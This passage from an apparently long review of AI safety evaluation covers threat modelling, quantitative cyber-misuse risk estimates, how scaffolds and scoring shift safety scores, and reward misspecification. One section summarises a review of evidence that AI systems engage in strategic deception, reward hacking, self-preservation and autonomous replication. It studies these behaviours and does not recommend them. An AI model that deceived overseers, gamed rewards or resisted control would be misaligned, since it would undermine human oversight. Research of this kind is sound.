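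The same method worked on flaws with quite different origins, which is encouraging. But the best fraction of parameters varied. About 3–10% gave the clearest separation for most of the self-trained models and 10–20% for the AuditBench models, while Gemma needed 15–25% to stand out from two other models. An auditor therefore has to try several fractions and needs a suitable comparison to interpret the results. Someone also has to suspect the behaviour beforehand, and Kane and colleagues haven't yet compared the method with other tools in a realistic audit.

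Two natural flaws are a small, non-random sample, since earlier tests had already revealed both. No benchmark includes natural flaws that existing methods can't find, so success on the known ones may overstate how well an audit would do on the rest.

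## How is misuse risk estimated across scenarios and experts?

Attack suites and audits can show that a system fails, but not how much harm would follow. The harm also depends on who would misuse the system, how often they would try, and what they would damage if they succeeded. AI developers address these questions by building threat models, which some researchers have started to quantify.

### Threat models in developers' safety frameworks

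A safety framework is a company's public policy for managing catastrophic risks from its AI models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to make a compelling case that it had mapped the most likely and consequential threat models before concluding that a model was safely below a dangerous level of capability. The policy described threat models as combinations of actors, attack pathways, capability bottlenecks and types of harm. The company also had to argue that no threat model it had left unevaluated carried substantial risk. If it couldn't make this case, it would treat the model as dangerous and strengthen its safeguards.

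A company can't fulfil the commitment about unevaluated threat models by testing those already in its ensemble more thoroughly, because it may have left out an important one. It has to explain how it chose the threat models and why that procedure would have revealed a serious omission. The climate scientists Parker discusses had the same difficulty, since nobody knew how wide the range of plausible climate models was.

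Anthropic (2026) calls version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in February 2026, a comprehensive rewrite. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company publishes reports that assess overall risk by considering capabilities, threat models and safeguards together. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the argument about misaligned AI systems consists of eight claims, and the seventh is that the threat modelling is sufficient.

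*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the outside organisation SaferAI, grades 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria and gives them low marks for risk modelling. Meta scored 41% and xAI 31%, mainly for publishing concrete scenarios or the steps that lead to harm. The other ten companies, including Anthropic under version 2.2 of its framework, scored between 4% and 29%. No company scored above 10% for having a process to discover unfamiliar kinds of risk, which a claim of completeness needs most.

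These grades measure what companies promise in writing, so a company with good but undocumented practices would score badly. They also depend on the grader. SaferAI gave Meta 21% overall and Google DeepMind 20%, while another review, AI Lab Watch, gave them 5% and 20%. SaferAI attributes such differences to its focus on explicit commitments, whereas other reviews also count things like published safety research.

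No company in the SaferAI review stated what combination of probability and severity of harm it would accept. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. To set such a limit, a company would need a way to estimate the probability. SaferAI has developed such a method, so it isn't a neutral judge of how much companies need it.

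### Four factors and a chain of steps

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) estimate how AI changes the expected damage from nine kinds of cyberattack. For each kind, they calculate

annual damage = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability of success × damage per success

With 100 actors, 10 attempts each a year, a 5% chance of success and $200,000 of damage per success, the expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI raised each of these four factors by 20%, the total would roughly double (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07). Modest increases in several factors can therefore matter as much as a large increase in one, and a test of a single capability could easily miss them.

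The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* by Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), counts 560 possible combinations of actor, target and type of attack. The nine that the team modelled range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. They include two matched pairs, ransomware against small and large companies and sabotage of small and large infrastructure, to test whether AI helps attackers move on to bigger targets. The team preferred historically common, realistic scenarios and included only those in which it expected AI to help attackers noticeably, so the share of the nine that show uplift is weak evidence about cyberattacks in general.

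To estimate the probability that an attack succeeds, Murray and colleagues divide it into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. They include a step only if failing at it would stop the attack. They then multiply the steps' probabilities of success, each estimated on the assumption that the attacker has completed the earlier steps.

An attacker can complete some steps in more than one way. If an attacker can try two independent methods with success rates of 30% and 40%, the step succeeds 58% of the time (0.3 + 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.4). If the attacker can try only one of them, the success rate is between 30% and 40%, depending on how often attackers choose each. If both methods have to work, the success rate is 12% (0.3 × 0.4).

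Murray and colleagues first estimated every factor for a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help, using incident data and case studies, and had a cybersecurity expert review each model. To check that reviewers weren't approving whatever they saw, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one expert, along with the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer, and subtler errors might have gone unnoticed.

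### Estimates tied to benchmark scores

Nobody has data on how many more ransomware attacks a given AI model would cause. Murray and colleagues therefore ask experts what value the factor would take if a particular benchmark task were the hardest one an AI model could solve. Once the experts have answered for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, an evaluator can use a new model's benchmark results to find the estimated risk without consulting the experts again.

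The tasks come from two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from security competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. The team considered about two dozen benchmarks and rejected most, often because they used multiple-choice questions or another AI model as the grader. Neither of the chosen benchmarks tests social engineering, the manipulation of people that phishing depends on. For steps like this, the experts had to guess what else a model that solves technical puzzles could do.

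A Bayesian network connects these parts. In this kind of diagram, each quantity has a probability distribution that depends on the quantities with arrows pointing to it. Here the arrows run from the benchmark results to the steps and the other factors, and from those to the annual damage.

Human experts went through the whole procedure for only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. That scenario has ten factors, each estimated at five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to make 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts then discussed their reasoning and made all the estimates again. Murray and colleagues approached 43 people, and nine agreed to take part.

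Because this takes weeks or months, the team also used simulated experts. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional profiles, such as the leader of a team that tests companies' defences by attacking them, and asked for estimates under each. The results for the other eight scenarios rely on these simulated experts.

### Sampling one expert at a time

The estimates are ranges, so the team combines them by Monte Carlo simulation. In each round, the simulation picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and calculates the annual damage. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of annual damage.

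Averaging the experts' estimates for each factor first can give a different answer from averaging their overall probabilities. Suppose an attack has five steps. One expert gives each step a 0.6 chance of success, and another gives each step 0.8. Their probabilities for the whole attack are 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08 and 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, which average 0.20. Averaging each step first gives 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17.

The lower figure does not account for a pattern in the experts' disagreement. The second expert gives the attacker a higher chance of success at every step, perhaps because they think defences are generally weak. If they are right about that, all five probabilities are high. Picking a new expert at random for each step would also lose this pattern, as the table shows.

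| What the computer draws | Mean probability | Standard deviation | Chance of drawing 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert for the whole attack | 0.20 | 0.12 | 1 in 2 |
| A new expert for each step | 0.17 | 0.05 | 1 in 32 |

The error in the mean is fairly small here. The loss of spread is more serious, because an evaluator who mixed the experts step by step would consider the second expert's conclusion very unlikely, even though half the panel holds it. The error in the mean also grows with the number of steps. With ten steps, averaging the final answers gives 0.057, twice the 0.028 from averaging each step.

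The order of averaging can matter even more for quantities, which have no upper limit. If one expert thinks AI will not change the number of actors, the number of attempts per actor or the damage per success, and another thinks it will quadruple all three, their multipliers for total damage are 1 and 64. These average 32.5, while averaging each factor first and then multiplying gives 2.5³, or about 16.

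Sampling one expert at a time still requires deciding how much weight each expert deserves. Murray and colleagues weight them equally, so one extreme view can dominate the mean. If eight experts expect AI to double the damage and a ninth expects it to multiply the damage by 100, the mean multiplier is about 13, which is far from every expert's estimate. Reporting the whole distribution lets readers see that one estimate is driving the mean.

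The procedure also treats each expert's uncertainties about different steps as independent. An expert who is unsure how good defences are may estimate every step too high or every step too low, but the procedure samples each step separately from that expert's ranges, so the resulting distribution is probably too narrow.

### Results at two levels of capability

Murray and colleagues compare a scenario in which attackers have no AI assistance with two in which they do. In one, attackers have the best AI available in October 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% of the Cybench tasks and the leading system on BountyBench solved 12.5%. In the other, they have an AI model that can solve every task in both benchmarks.

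With the AI of October 2025, expected damage was higher than the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios and increased most for phishing by amateurs. With an AI model that solves both benchmarks, the estimates were significantly higher again. Attackers' skill was not clearly related to how much AI helped them.

The effect of target size was also unclear in the two matched pairs. In the ransomware pair, the number of attackers rose for small companies but hardly changed for large ones. In the infrastructure pair, the number of attackers rose more for large targets, but the number of successful attacks rose more for small ones.

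To find out which factor mattered most, the team used Shapley values, a method for dividing credit among contributors. Because the four factors multiply, the calculation is simple:

share of factor i = log(uplift of i) / sum of |log(uplift)| over all factors

If AI doubles the number of actors, quadruples the chance of success and changes nothing else, their shares are 33% and 67%. No factor dominated across the nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per actor was never the largest contributor. With the AI of October 2025, the data-breach scenario had one of the largest increases in the number of attacks but no increase in their chance of success. An evaluator who looked only at the chance of success would have missed that added risk.

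In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states, expected damage was lower with AI than without it. The simulated experts attributed this to AI tools that could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also attribute it to the simulated experts often giving narrower and more symmetric ranges than those in the baseline.

The formula for the mean shows why this matters. For quantities, the team uses a distribution with a lowest value a, a most likely value m and a highest value b, whose mean is

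(a + 4m + b) / 6

If the baseline runs from 1 to 9 with a most likely value of 2, its mean is 3. If a simulated expert also thinks 2 is most likely but gives a range of 1 to 3, the mean falls by a third, to 2. If the means for the number of actors, the number of attempts and the damage all fell by a third, the total would fall by about 70%. The apparent benefit of AI to defenders in these two scenarios may therefore come largely from how the simulated experts express uncertainty. The same effect could be hiding some of the uplift in the other seven scenarios.

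The October 2025 results labeled "state of the art" are out of date, since much more capable models have appeared in the past year. Evaluators can enter a newer model's benchmark results, but only up to the hardest task, so the risk models give the same estimate for a model that barely solves both benchmarks and one that is far better. The team's criteria require benchmarks on which the best models score well below the maximum, so evaluators have to replace a nearly solved benchmark and collect new estimates for its successor.

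### Human and simulated experts

The nine human experts disagreed widely. Their estimates of the number of actors or the damage per attack varied much more than their estimates of probabilities, and the spread grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. The probability estimates varied less partly because a probability can't exceed 1, but the experts may also have been unsure what solving a hard benchmark task implies about real attacks.

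Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group mean, as perhaps they should if they know their view is unusual. The correlation between distance from the mean and width of the range averaged 0.38, but it varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. Some estimates looked like mistakes. One expert's value for a factor with AI was three times lower than the baseline, and another expert gave the same value for every task, however hard.

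The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. These errors also multiply, so if the estimates for actors, attempts and damage were all 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of about 37. This helps explain why the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times as large, even though the two groups nearly agreed on every step of an attack.

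The comparison doesn't show which group is right, since nobody has measured the true uplift. But the simulated experts sometimes estimated less uplift for a harder task than for an easier one, which is a clear error because the instructions said the AI model in question could solve all the easier tasks too. They also disagreed with one another less than the human experts did. As with the correlated judges discussed earlier, this may reflect shared errors, because all five were the same model with different instructions.

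Murray and colleagues checked the simulated experts' estimates in several ways before using them widely. The estimates generally rose with the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, changed sensibly when attackers or defenders were stronger, and followed the reasoning of one of two groups of human experts. When the team used Cybench and BountyBench results for the same AI models, the uplift estimates differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. These checks rule out estimates that are mostly noise, but not a consistent tendency to underestimate quantities, which the comparison with human experts suggests.

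### How uncertain are the totals?

In almost every scenario, the range of plausible damage widened as AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues calculated how much knowing each of the four factors would change the distribution of total damage, and found that no single factor accounted for most of the uncertainty. Better data on one factor, such as the number of attackers, would therefore help but leave much of the uncertainty in place.

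The human experts' distribution also grew a longer tail of very high damage as capability increased, until its mean lay above the middle half of the simulated results. The simulated experts showed no such pattern, and their uncertainty was similar at all three capability levels and lowest for the AI of October 2025.

Even the human estimates probably understate the extremes. The experts gave ranges for the average damage per attack, and people find it hard to account for rare catastrophes in an average. If one attack in 1,000 costs $1 billion and the others cost $200,000 each, the average is about $1.2 million, and most of it comes from an event an expert may never have seen. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling such events separately.

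They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, but consider the results useful for relative judgements, such as which risks to tackle first. The advice about exact numbers is right. Some caution is also necessary with the relative judgements, because ranges were narrowed more in some scenarios than in others, which could change their order. The models are more useful for finding where people disagree. Two people who reach different totals can compare their factors one by one and see whether they disagree about the number of attackers or the strength of the defences.

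### Assumptions common to all nine scenarios

The ensemble's nine scenarios differ in actor, target and type of attack, but they have the same form, draw on the same source of evidence and use the same set of simulated experts. Uplift in seven of them is therefore much weaker evidence than seven independent findings would be.

All nine multiply the same four factors. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that these factors may be linked, for example because a higher chance of success could attract more actors. Multiplication also fails for attacks that nobody attempts today, because the baseline number of actors is zero and any multiple of it is still zero, even when AI makes the attack possible. These attacks may be some of the most important cases, and choosing historically common scenarios makes them less likely to be included.

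Every scenario also assumes that each step is necessary and either succeeds or fails completely. Real attackers may get around a failed step in ways the model doesn't include. In the five-step example, where each step has a 0.7 probability of success, giving one step an independent alternative with a 50% chance of success raises that step's probability to 0.85 and the whole attack's from 0.17 to 0.20. Leaving out such alternatives would lower the estimated probability of success in any scenario, but it needn't lower the estimated uplift, because the baseline leaves them out too.

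The benchmarks are another weakness shared by all nine models. If solving security puzzles is a poor guide to what AI does for real attackers, all nine are wrong for the same reason, and adding experts or simulation rounds won't help. None includes defenders who respond with their own AI, which could make the estimates too high. All nine also assume that attackers have full access to the AI model's capabilities. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the chance of getting past the AI model's safeguards, which tests with attack suites could help estimate. This seems worthwhile now that the cost of jailbreaking leading models differs so much between developers.

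The choice of simulated experts is the easiest of these assumptions to vary. Estimates from several developers' models would show whether the low figures for quantities are peculiar to Claude Sonnet 4.5, although different models could still share the error. Human estimates for a second scenario would be a stronger test. Phishing would suit this test because the simulated experts estimated the largest uplift there and neither benchmark tests the main skill involved.

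## Does a safety score survive changes in how the test is run?

The risk models in the previous section take benchmark scores as inputs, and a benchmark score depends on how the evaluator ran the test. Psychologists can check how much such choices matter with a multiverse analysis, in which they run every defensible combination of choices and report all the results. AI evaluators have started to do the same with safety tests.

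### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) proposed the method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*. Researchers must decide which data to exclude and how to code the rest, so one set of raw data can become many data sets, each with its own result. Steegen and colleagues used research on how fertility affects women's religiosity and political attitudes as their example, and found that analysing a single data set could be misleading.

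Independent teams make different choices. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes an earlier project in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine didn't.

A specification is one complete combination of choices, and each specification is one member of the ensemble. A specification curve plots the result for each specification, sorted from lowest to highest. Marks under each point show which options produced it, so a reader can see, for example, whether all the low results come from the same option.

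In an AI safety test, the evaluator makes at least six such choices:

- the wording of the prompt
- the answer format, such as multiple choice or free text
- the scaffold, which is the software around the model that gives it tools or splits up its task
- the sampling, including the temperature and the number of attempts
- the scoring rule
- the judge, if the scoring rule needs one

The wording of the test prompt can matter as much as the judge's instructions did in Zhang's experiment. *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) compared methods of generating text with one model on school maths problems, using four prompt templates with the same meaning. Accuracy varied much more between templates than between settings of the method under study, so an apparent gain from a new method may come from its prompt.

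### Six models and three scaffolds

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models the same questions directly and through three scaffolds. In the ReAct scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools. In the multi-agent scaffold, a second copy of the model criticises the answer and the first copy may revise it once. In the map-reduce scaffold, the model splits the question into sub-questions, answers each separately and combines the answers.

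The 2,617 questions came from four benchmarks, which cover social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's stated opinions) and whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The questions produced 60,112 scored responses. On average, 75.9% of responses were safe with direct questions, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the multi-agent scaffold and 68.6% with map-reduce.

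Results varied widely between the models in these averages. The table shows changes in percentage points, and a positive number means the score became safer. Gringras excluded Gemini's sycophancy results because a different Gemini model had answered those questions, and left Gemini out of the format experiment in the last column.

| Model | All benchmarks: map-reduce minus direct | Sycophancy: map-reduce minus direct | Sycophancy: free text minus multiple choice |
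|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −15.5 | −16.8 | +32.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −15.1 | −4.2 | +16.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | −6.9 | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | −6.1 | +1.2 | +31.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +0.9 | +18.8 | +14.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +0.8 | – | – |

Map-reduce changed the average sycophancy score by only 0.4 points because Opus became much more sycophantic and Llama much less. The average would therefore be almost uninformative for a developer planning to use either model.

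Much of the loss from map-reduce may come from how it alters the test. Most of the benchmarks are multiple choice, but the calls that answer the sub-questions almost never include the answer options. Gringras put the options back for 200 questions on bias and truthfulness. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none for Llama.

To isolate the effect of answer format, Gringras gave five of the models 220 questions in both multiple-choice and free-text form. Free-text scores were 4.8 points higher on bias, 5.7 on truthfulness and 19.6 on sycophancy, but 9.2 points lower on general knowledge. The format also changed which model looked least sycophantic. GPT-5.2 led Opus by 57.1% to 42.1% in multiple choice but trailed it by 60.0% to 75.0% in free text. A program scored the multiple-choice answers and an AI judge scored the free text,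 so part of each gap may come from the change in scoring method.

The instructions inside a scaffold also affect the score. In another experiment, each model made the same number of calls but received milder or stronger instructions to check for bias. The strongest instructions lowered accuracy on the bias benchmark for all six models, by 2.3 to 22.0 points. Much of the loss came from questions where the passage contained the answer but the model said it couldn't tell. So knowing that a scaffold is "multi-agent" or "map-reduce" isn't enough to predict its effect.

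### Which conclusions held?

Gringras drew a specification curve from the 18 combinations of three sets of benchmarks, three sets of models and two ways of treating answers that the scoring program couldn't read. Map-reduce significantly lowered safety in all 18. In a broader curve, it lowered safety in 249 of the 256 specifications that included it.

The 18 out of 18 shows that the result doesn't depend on the choices Gringras varied, but no specification tested the change that would have mattered most, which is leaving out truthfulness. The score on that benchmark fell by 19.3 points, and without it the published figures imply an average decline of only about 1.5 points. The alternative sets of benchmarks left out either sycophancy or refusals, and map-reduce didn't lower the average score on either.

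The multi-agent result was less stable. This scaffold lowered safety by 0.8 points in the main analysis but significantly improved it in 74.2% of the specifications in the broader curve. An effect this small may not matter in practice, and Gringras found that it was within 2 points of zero, a margin set before data collection. But someone could still have found a specification to support either recommending or criticising the scaffold.

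Changing the scoring rule affected the results most. An early version of the paper used keywords to detect refusals. When Gringras replaced the keywords with an AI judge, only one of five exploratory findings stayed much the same. For example, a decline of 14.2 points for DeepSeek became a rise of 3.6 points.

Gringras also calculates that the choice of benchmark explains 15.1% of the variation in outcomes and the scaffold only 0.5%. This doesn't mean that scaffolds are unimportant, because the benchmarks measure different things and differ greatly in difficulty, with average direct scores from 33.8% for sycophancy to 90.8% for bias. Scaffold effects in opposite directions also cancel out in the 0.5%.

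### Are stronger models less sensitive?

Evaluators who test for dangerous capabilities have a different reason to worry about scaffolds, since a poor one can make a capable model look harmless. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted before collecting data that scaffolds would matter less for stronger models, then tested this on GAIA. The benchmark's tasks are meant for general assistants and involve searching the web, reading files and reasoning over many steps. Five models attempted 139 tasks three times each with ReAct and with two scaffolds that plan the task first.

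For each model, Starace measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst scaffold. On the easier tasks, the gap shrank as expected, from 25 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 13 for Sonnet 4.6 and 3 for Opus 4.7. On the harder tasks, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest of the three, was the most sensitive to the choice of scaffold. It got 84% of those tasks right with its best scaffold and 56% with its worst, ReAct.

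These figures leave out attempts that failed because of a software fault affecting the Claude models. When Starace counted those attempts as wrong answers, the gap for Opus fell from 28 to 14 points on the harder tasks and rose from 3 to 13 on the easier ones. The measured sensitivity to scaffolds therefore depends on how these failed attempts are scored. ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, so the 28-point gap reflects the combined effect of scaffold and tools.

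Random variation alone also produces a positive gap, because the best of three scores can't be lower than the worst. The 6-point gap for GPT-5.5 on the harder tasks is therefore weak evidence of a real effect. A 28-point gap is much too large to explain this way.

### Scoring multiple-choice answers

Even a multiple-choice test can be scored in several ways. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) scored 31 models on three knowledge benchmarks using the usual rule, one point per correct answer, and six alternatives from education research. One is negative marking, which lets the model abstain and subtracts 1/(n − 1) points for a wrong answer to a question with n options. With four options, a random guess then earns 1/4 × 1 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0 points on average. Another lets the model try again after a wrong answer, but a correct answer earns fewer points with each extra attempt.

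Almost any change to a test shifts models' ranks slightly, so the study also reworded the usual prompt as a control. Four of the six alternatives changed the ranks more than the rewording did. Negative marking and a scheme that rewards well-judged confidence kept the ranks close to those from the usual test.

This control would also be useful in safety tests, because it shows the evaluator how much change to expect from wording alone. The scoring rules reward different abilities, such as ruling out wrong answers or correcting a mistake, so a change in rank doesn't show that either rule is wrong. The evaluator has to decide which ability the safety claim is about.

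### Stricter and more generous raters

Reviews of the evidence on AI risk also depend on scoring. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. Three authors rated how well each study measured the property, how much of it the study covered, and whether the results would apply outside the experiment. Fixed rules then turned these ratings into a verdict on each property. The verdicts describe the quality and direction of the evidence and are not probabilities.

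Uuk and colleagues then worked out which verdicts a stricter or a more generous rater could have reached.

| Property | Original verdict | Stricter rater | More generous rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | No change | Highly plausible |
| Agency | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralization, persuasion, reward hacking and self-preservation (same verdicts for all four) | Weakly plausible | Speculative | No change |
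| Autonomous replication | Speculative | No change | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |

Every verdict changes under at least one of the two raters. Strategic deception is the only property that stays at least weakly plausible throughout, and it has the most evidence, with seven assessments. Situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) is the only property whose verdict reverses direction.

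A stricter rater reaches a more confident verdict on situational awareness, probably because of the rule for combining studies. Under that rule, a property can be rated "highly implausible" only if no adequate study supports it. One strong study found against situational awareness, and a strict rater may disqualify the weaker studies that support it. Uuk and colleagues varied the ratings but not the rules, so the table probably understates how much the verdicts depend on their method. The studies cover only models released up to mid-2025, so the verdicts may not apply to current ones.

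### 729 runs

If each of the six choices in a safety test has three defensible options, the test can be run in 3⁶ = 729 ways. Running all of them on the 2,617 questions that Gringras used would take about 1.9 million responses per model, compared with about 10,500 in the actual study.

The evaluator can often avoid some of these runs by applying a different scoring rule or judge to existing responses. The other four choices have 3⁴ = 81 combinations, so the evaluator can collect 81 sets of responses and score each set in nine ways. This doesn't work for a scheme like negative marking, which changes the model's instructions as well as the scoring.

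Another option is to run a random sample of the combinations. Suppose a safety claim fails in 36 of the 729, or about 5%. A random sample of 60 has about a 4% chance of missing all 36. But if the claim fails in just one combination, the sample has a 92% chance of missing it. Random sampling is therefore a good way to estimate how often a claim fails, but it is likely to miss rare failures.

A fractional design runs a systematically chosen subset of the possible combinations. Three choices, each with options numbered 0, 1 and 2, have 27 combinations, and the evaluator runs only nine of them. These nine cover every combination of the first two choices. The option for the third choice is the remainder when the sum of the first two numbers is divided by 3, so 1 and 2 give 0. Each option then appears in three runs, and any two options from different choices appear together exactly once. With six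 such choices, 18 runs are enough for every pair of options from different choices to appear equally often.

With a small design, however, an evaluator can mistake an interaction between some choices for the effect of another. Gringras's sycophancy result was an interaction, since map-reduce helped one model and harmed another. An evaluator should therefore run every combination of the choices most likely to interact, such as model and scaffold, and only some combinations of the rest. A fractional design with 243 runs, a third of the total, can estimate the interaction between every pair of choices if interactions among four or more choices are negligible.

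### Who chooses the specifications?

Researchers decide which analytic choices count as defensible, so someone who wants a particular result can include more of the options that favour it. The usual remedy is to fix the set before seeing any results. *The Systematic Multiverse Analysis Registration Tool for defining multiverse analyses* is meant to help with this. Gringras registered a list of 29 analytic choices in advance, so readers can see that Gringras planned 1,000 to 2,000 specifications, while the main curve has 18 and the broader one 384.

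Registering a plan doesn't ensure that it's a good one, though. Gringras first registered a different set of questions as the sycophancy test, but they turned out to test factual knowledge about AI, so he had to add a new benchmark. There are also far too many combinations of choices to run them all, since 29 choices give about 537 million combinations even with only two options each.

Another objection is that counting specifications doesn't give a probability. Suppose one of the three answer formats is free text, the other two are versions of multiple choice, and a claim fails whenever the answers are free text. The claim then fails in a third of the 729 specifications. If the evaluator adds two more versions of multiple choice, the claim fails in only a fifth, although the model hasn't changed. The best response is to publish the whole distribution and show which options produce the failures.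 Readers who know how people will use the model can then apply their own weights.

AI agents make both multiverse analysis and its abuse much easier. Bertran and colleagues had agents based on four language models carry out 4,946 analyses of three data sets. They told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraged others to search for an analysis that supported it. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis differed between these two extremes by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the data set. Just calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made a modest difference.

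An AI auditor rejected a third of all the analyses, and 57% of those from the agents most strongly encouraged to search. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was also one of the four models that did the analyses, so it may have missed some of the errors it tends to make.

Bertran and colleagues recommend publishing the exact prompts and the full range of results. To show how agents can help check published work, they gave agents the documented method of one team from the red-card project and let them depart from it where they saw good reason to. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original figure, which suggests that the team's undocumented choices made little difference.

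Gringras built the test software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the six models under test. Leaving Opus out of the analysis reduced map-reduce's average harm from 7.3 to 5.6 points. That check can't rule out subtler problems, such as prompts that happen to suit Opus, so Gringras calls for an independent team to repeat the study with software built using a different model.

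## Where do shared assumptions fail for learned systems?

Even if all 729 runs of a safety test agreed, they would still share some assumptions. An ensemble represents an evaluator's real uncertainty only if at least one member is close to the truth, the members' scores mean the same thing, the members cover the alternatives that matter, and the system behaves during the test as it will in use. Each of these conditions can fail when the members or the system under test are trained models.

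### When no candidate is right

Bayes' rule divides probability among the candidates it is given. If they are all wrong, their probabilities still add up to one, and more data usually shifts probability towards the candidate that predicts the data best.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught her eye. She never noticed the cheaper, plainer pack. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging. The robot learns from her choice c, out of a set of options C, with a formula like the one for Alice's proxy:

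P(c | r, C) = exp(β · r(c)) / (sum of exp(β · r(c′)) over all options c′ in C)

where r is a candidate reward function and β again measures skill.

Suppose β is 1 and the robot considers two reward functions. The "value" function gives the plain pack 2 points and the flashy one 1, and the "packaging" function reverses these scores. The shopper wants value, but she only sees the flashy pack, so she buys it every time. The robot expects a value shopper to do this 27% of the time and a packaging shopper 73% of the time. Each purchase therefore multiplies the odds in favour of "packaging" by about 2.7.

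| Purchases | Confidence in "packaging" if the robot assumes she saw both packs | If it knows she saw only one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 50% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 50% |

After ten purchases, nearly every reward function drawn from this posterior would be the wrong one. The ensemble members would hardly disagree, and an evaluator would normally take that agreement as a good sign.

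The robot does better with a larger set of candidates. Suppose it also considers that the shopper may have overlooked the plain pack, whichever taste she has, and starts with all four possibilities equally likely. After ten purchases, it is 98% sure that she overlooked the plain pack, and its odds on her taste are back to almost even.

Freedman and colleagues measured the harm a robot does when it is wrong about which options a person considered, using simulations where the person demonstrates a path across a grid map with lava. The median loss was zero for every type of mistake they tried. The large losses came when the robot's assumed set included the best path but the person hadn't considered it, and the person had considered some paths that the robot left out. The average loss was then 2.06 points and the largest was 24.7, in a task where reaching the goal was worth 2. In the worst of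 these cases, the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's set, so the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants. When the robot's set included everything the person had considered, the average loss was at most 0.23. Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest making the assumed set too large rather than too small, though they drew the sets at random and real people's blind spots may follow a different pattern.

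Missing features cause a similar problem. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers what a person wants from their orders, then decides whether to obey. With a correct model, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys, because it can correct the person's mistakes. But if its reward functions lack a feature that the person cares about, it can do worse than the robot that always obeys. Irrelevant extra features are much less harmful, and a robot that had them still did better than one that always obeyed.

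Suppose the robot knows two features of each action, and three actions have the values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). However the robot weights the features, the first or third action scores at least as high as the second. If the person orders the second for a reason that neither feature captures, the robot treats the order as a mistake and never follows it.

### Different numbers, same behaviour

Disagreement between reward functions is also hard to interpret, because two functions can give very different numbers and still rank every possible behaviour in the same order. Suppose an agent walks from a starting point through a hallway to a goal, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. One reward function gives 0 points for entering the hallway and 10 for reaching the goal, for a total of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Another gives 5.4 and 4, for a total of 5.4 + 0.9 × 4 = 9.

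The second function comes from the first by potential shaping:

R′ = R + γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Φ assigns a number to each state, here 6 to the hallway and 0 to the other two. The agent gets a bonus for entering the hallway and loses the same amount on leaving. An ensemble with both functions would disagree widely at each step, and a variance penalty would needlessly reduce the agent's reward. The constants that reward models add for each prompt are a simpler case of the same problem.

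*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which reward functions can't be told apart using various kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts. Watching someone act perfectly leaves more ambiguity than almost any other source. Comparisons from people who make mistakes can reveal more than error-free comparisons, which show only which option is better. If the mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the share of people who prefer one option also shows how much better it is. Real mistakes may not follow that formula.

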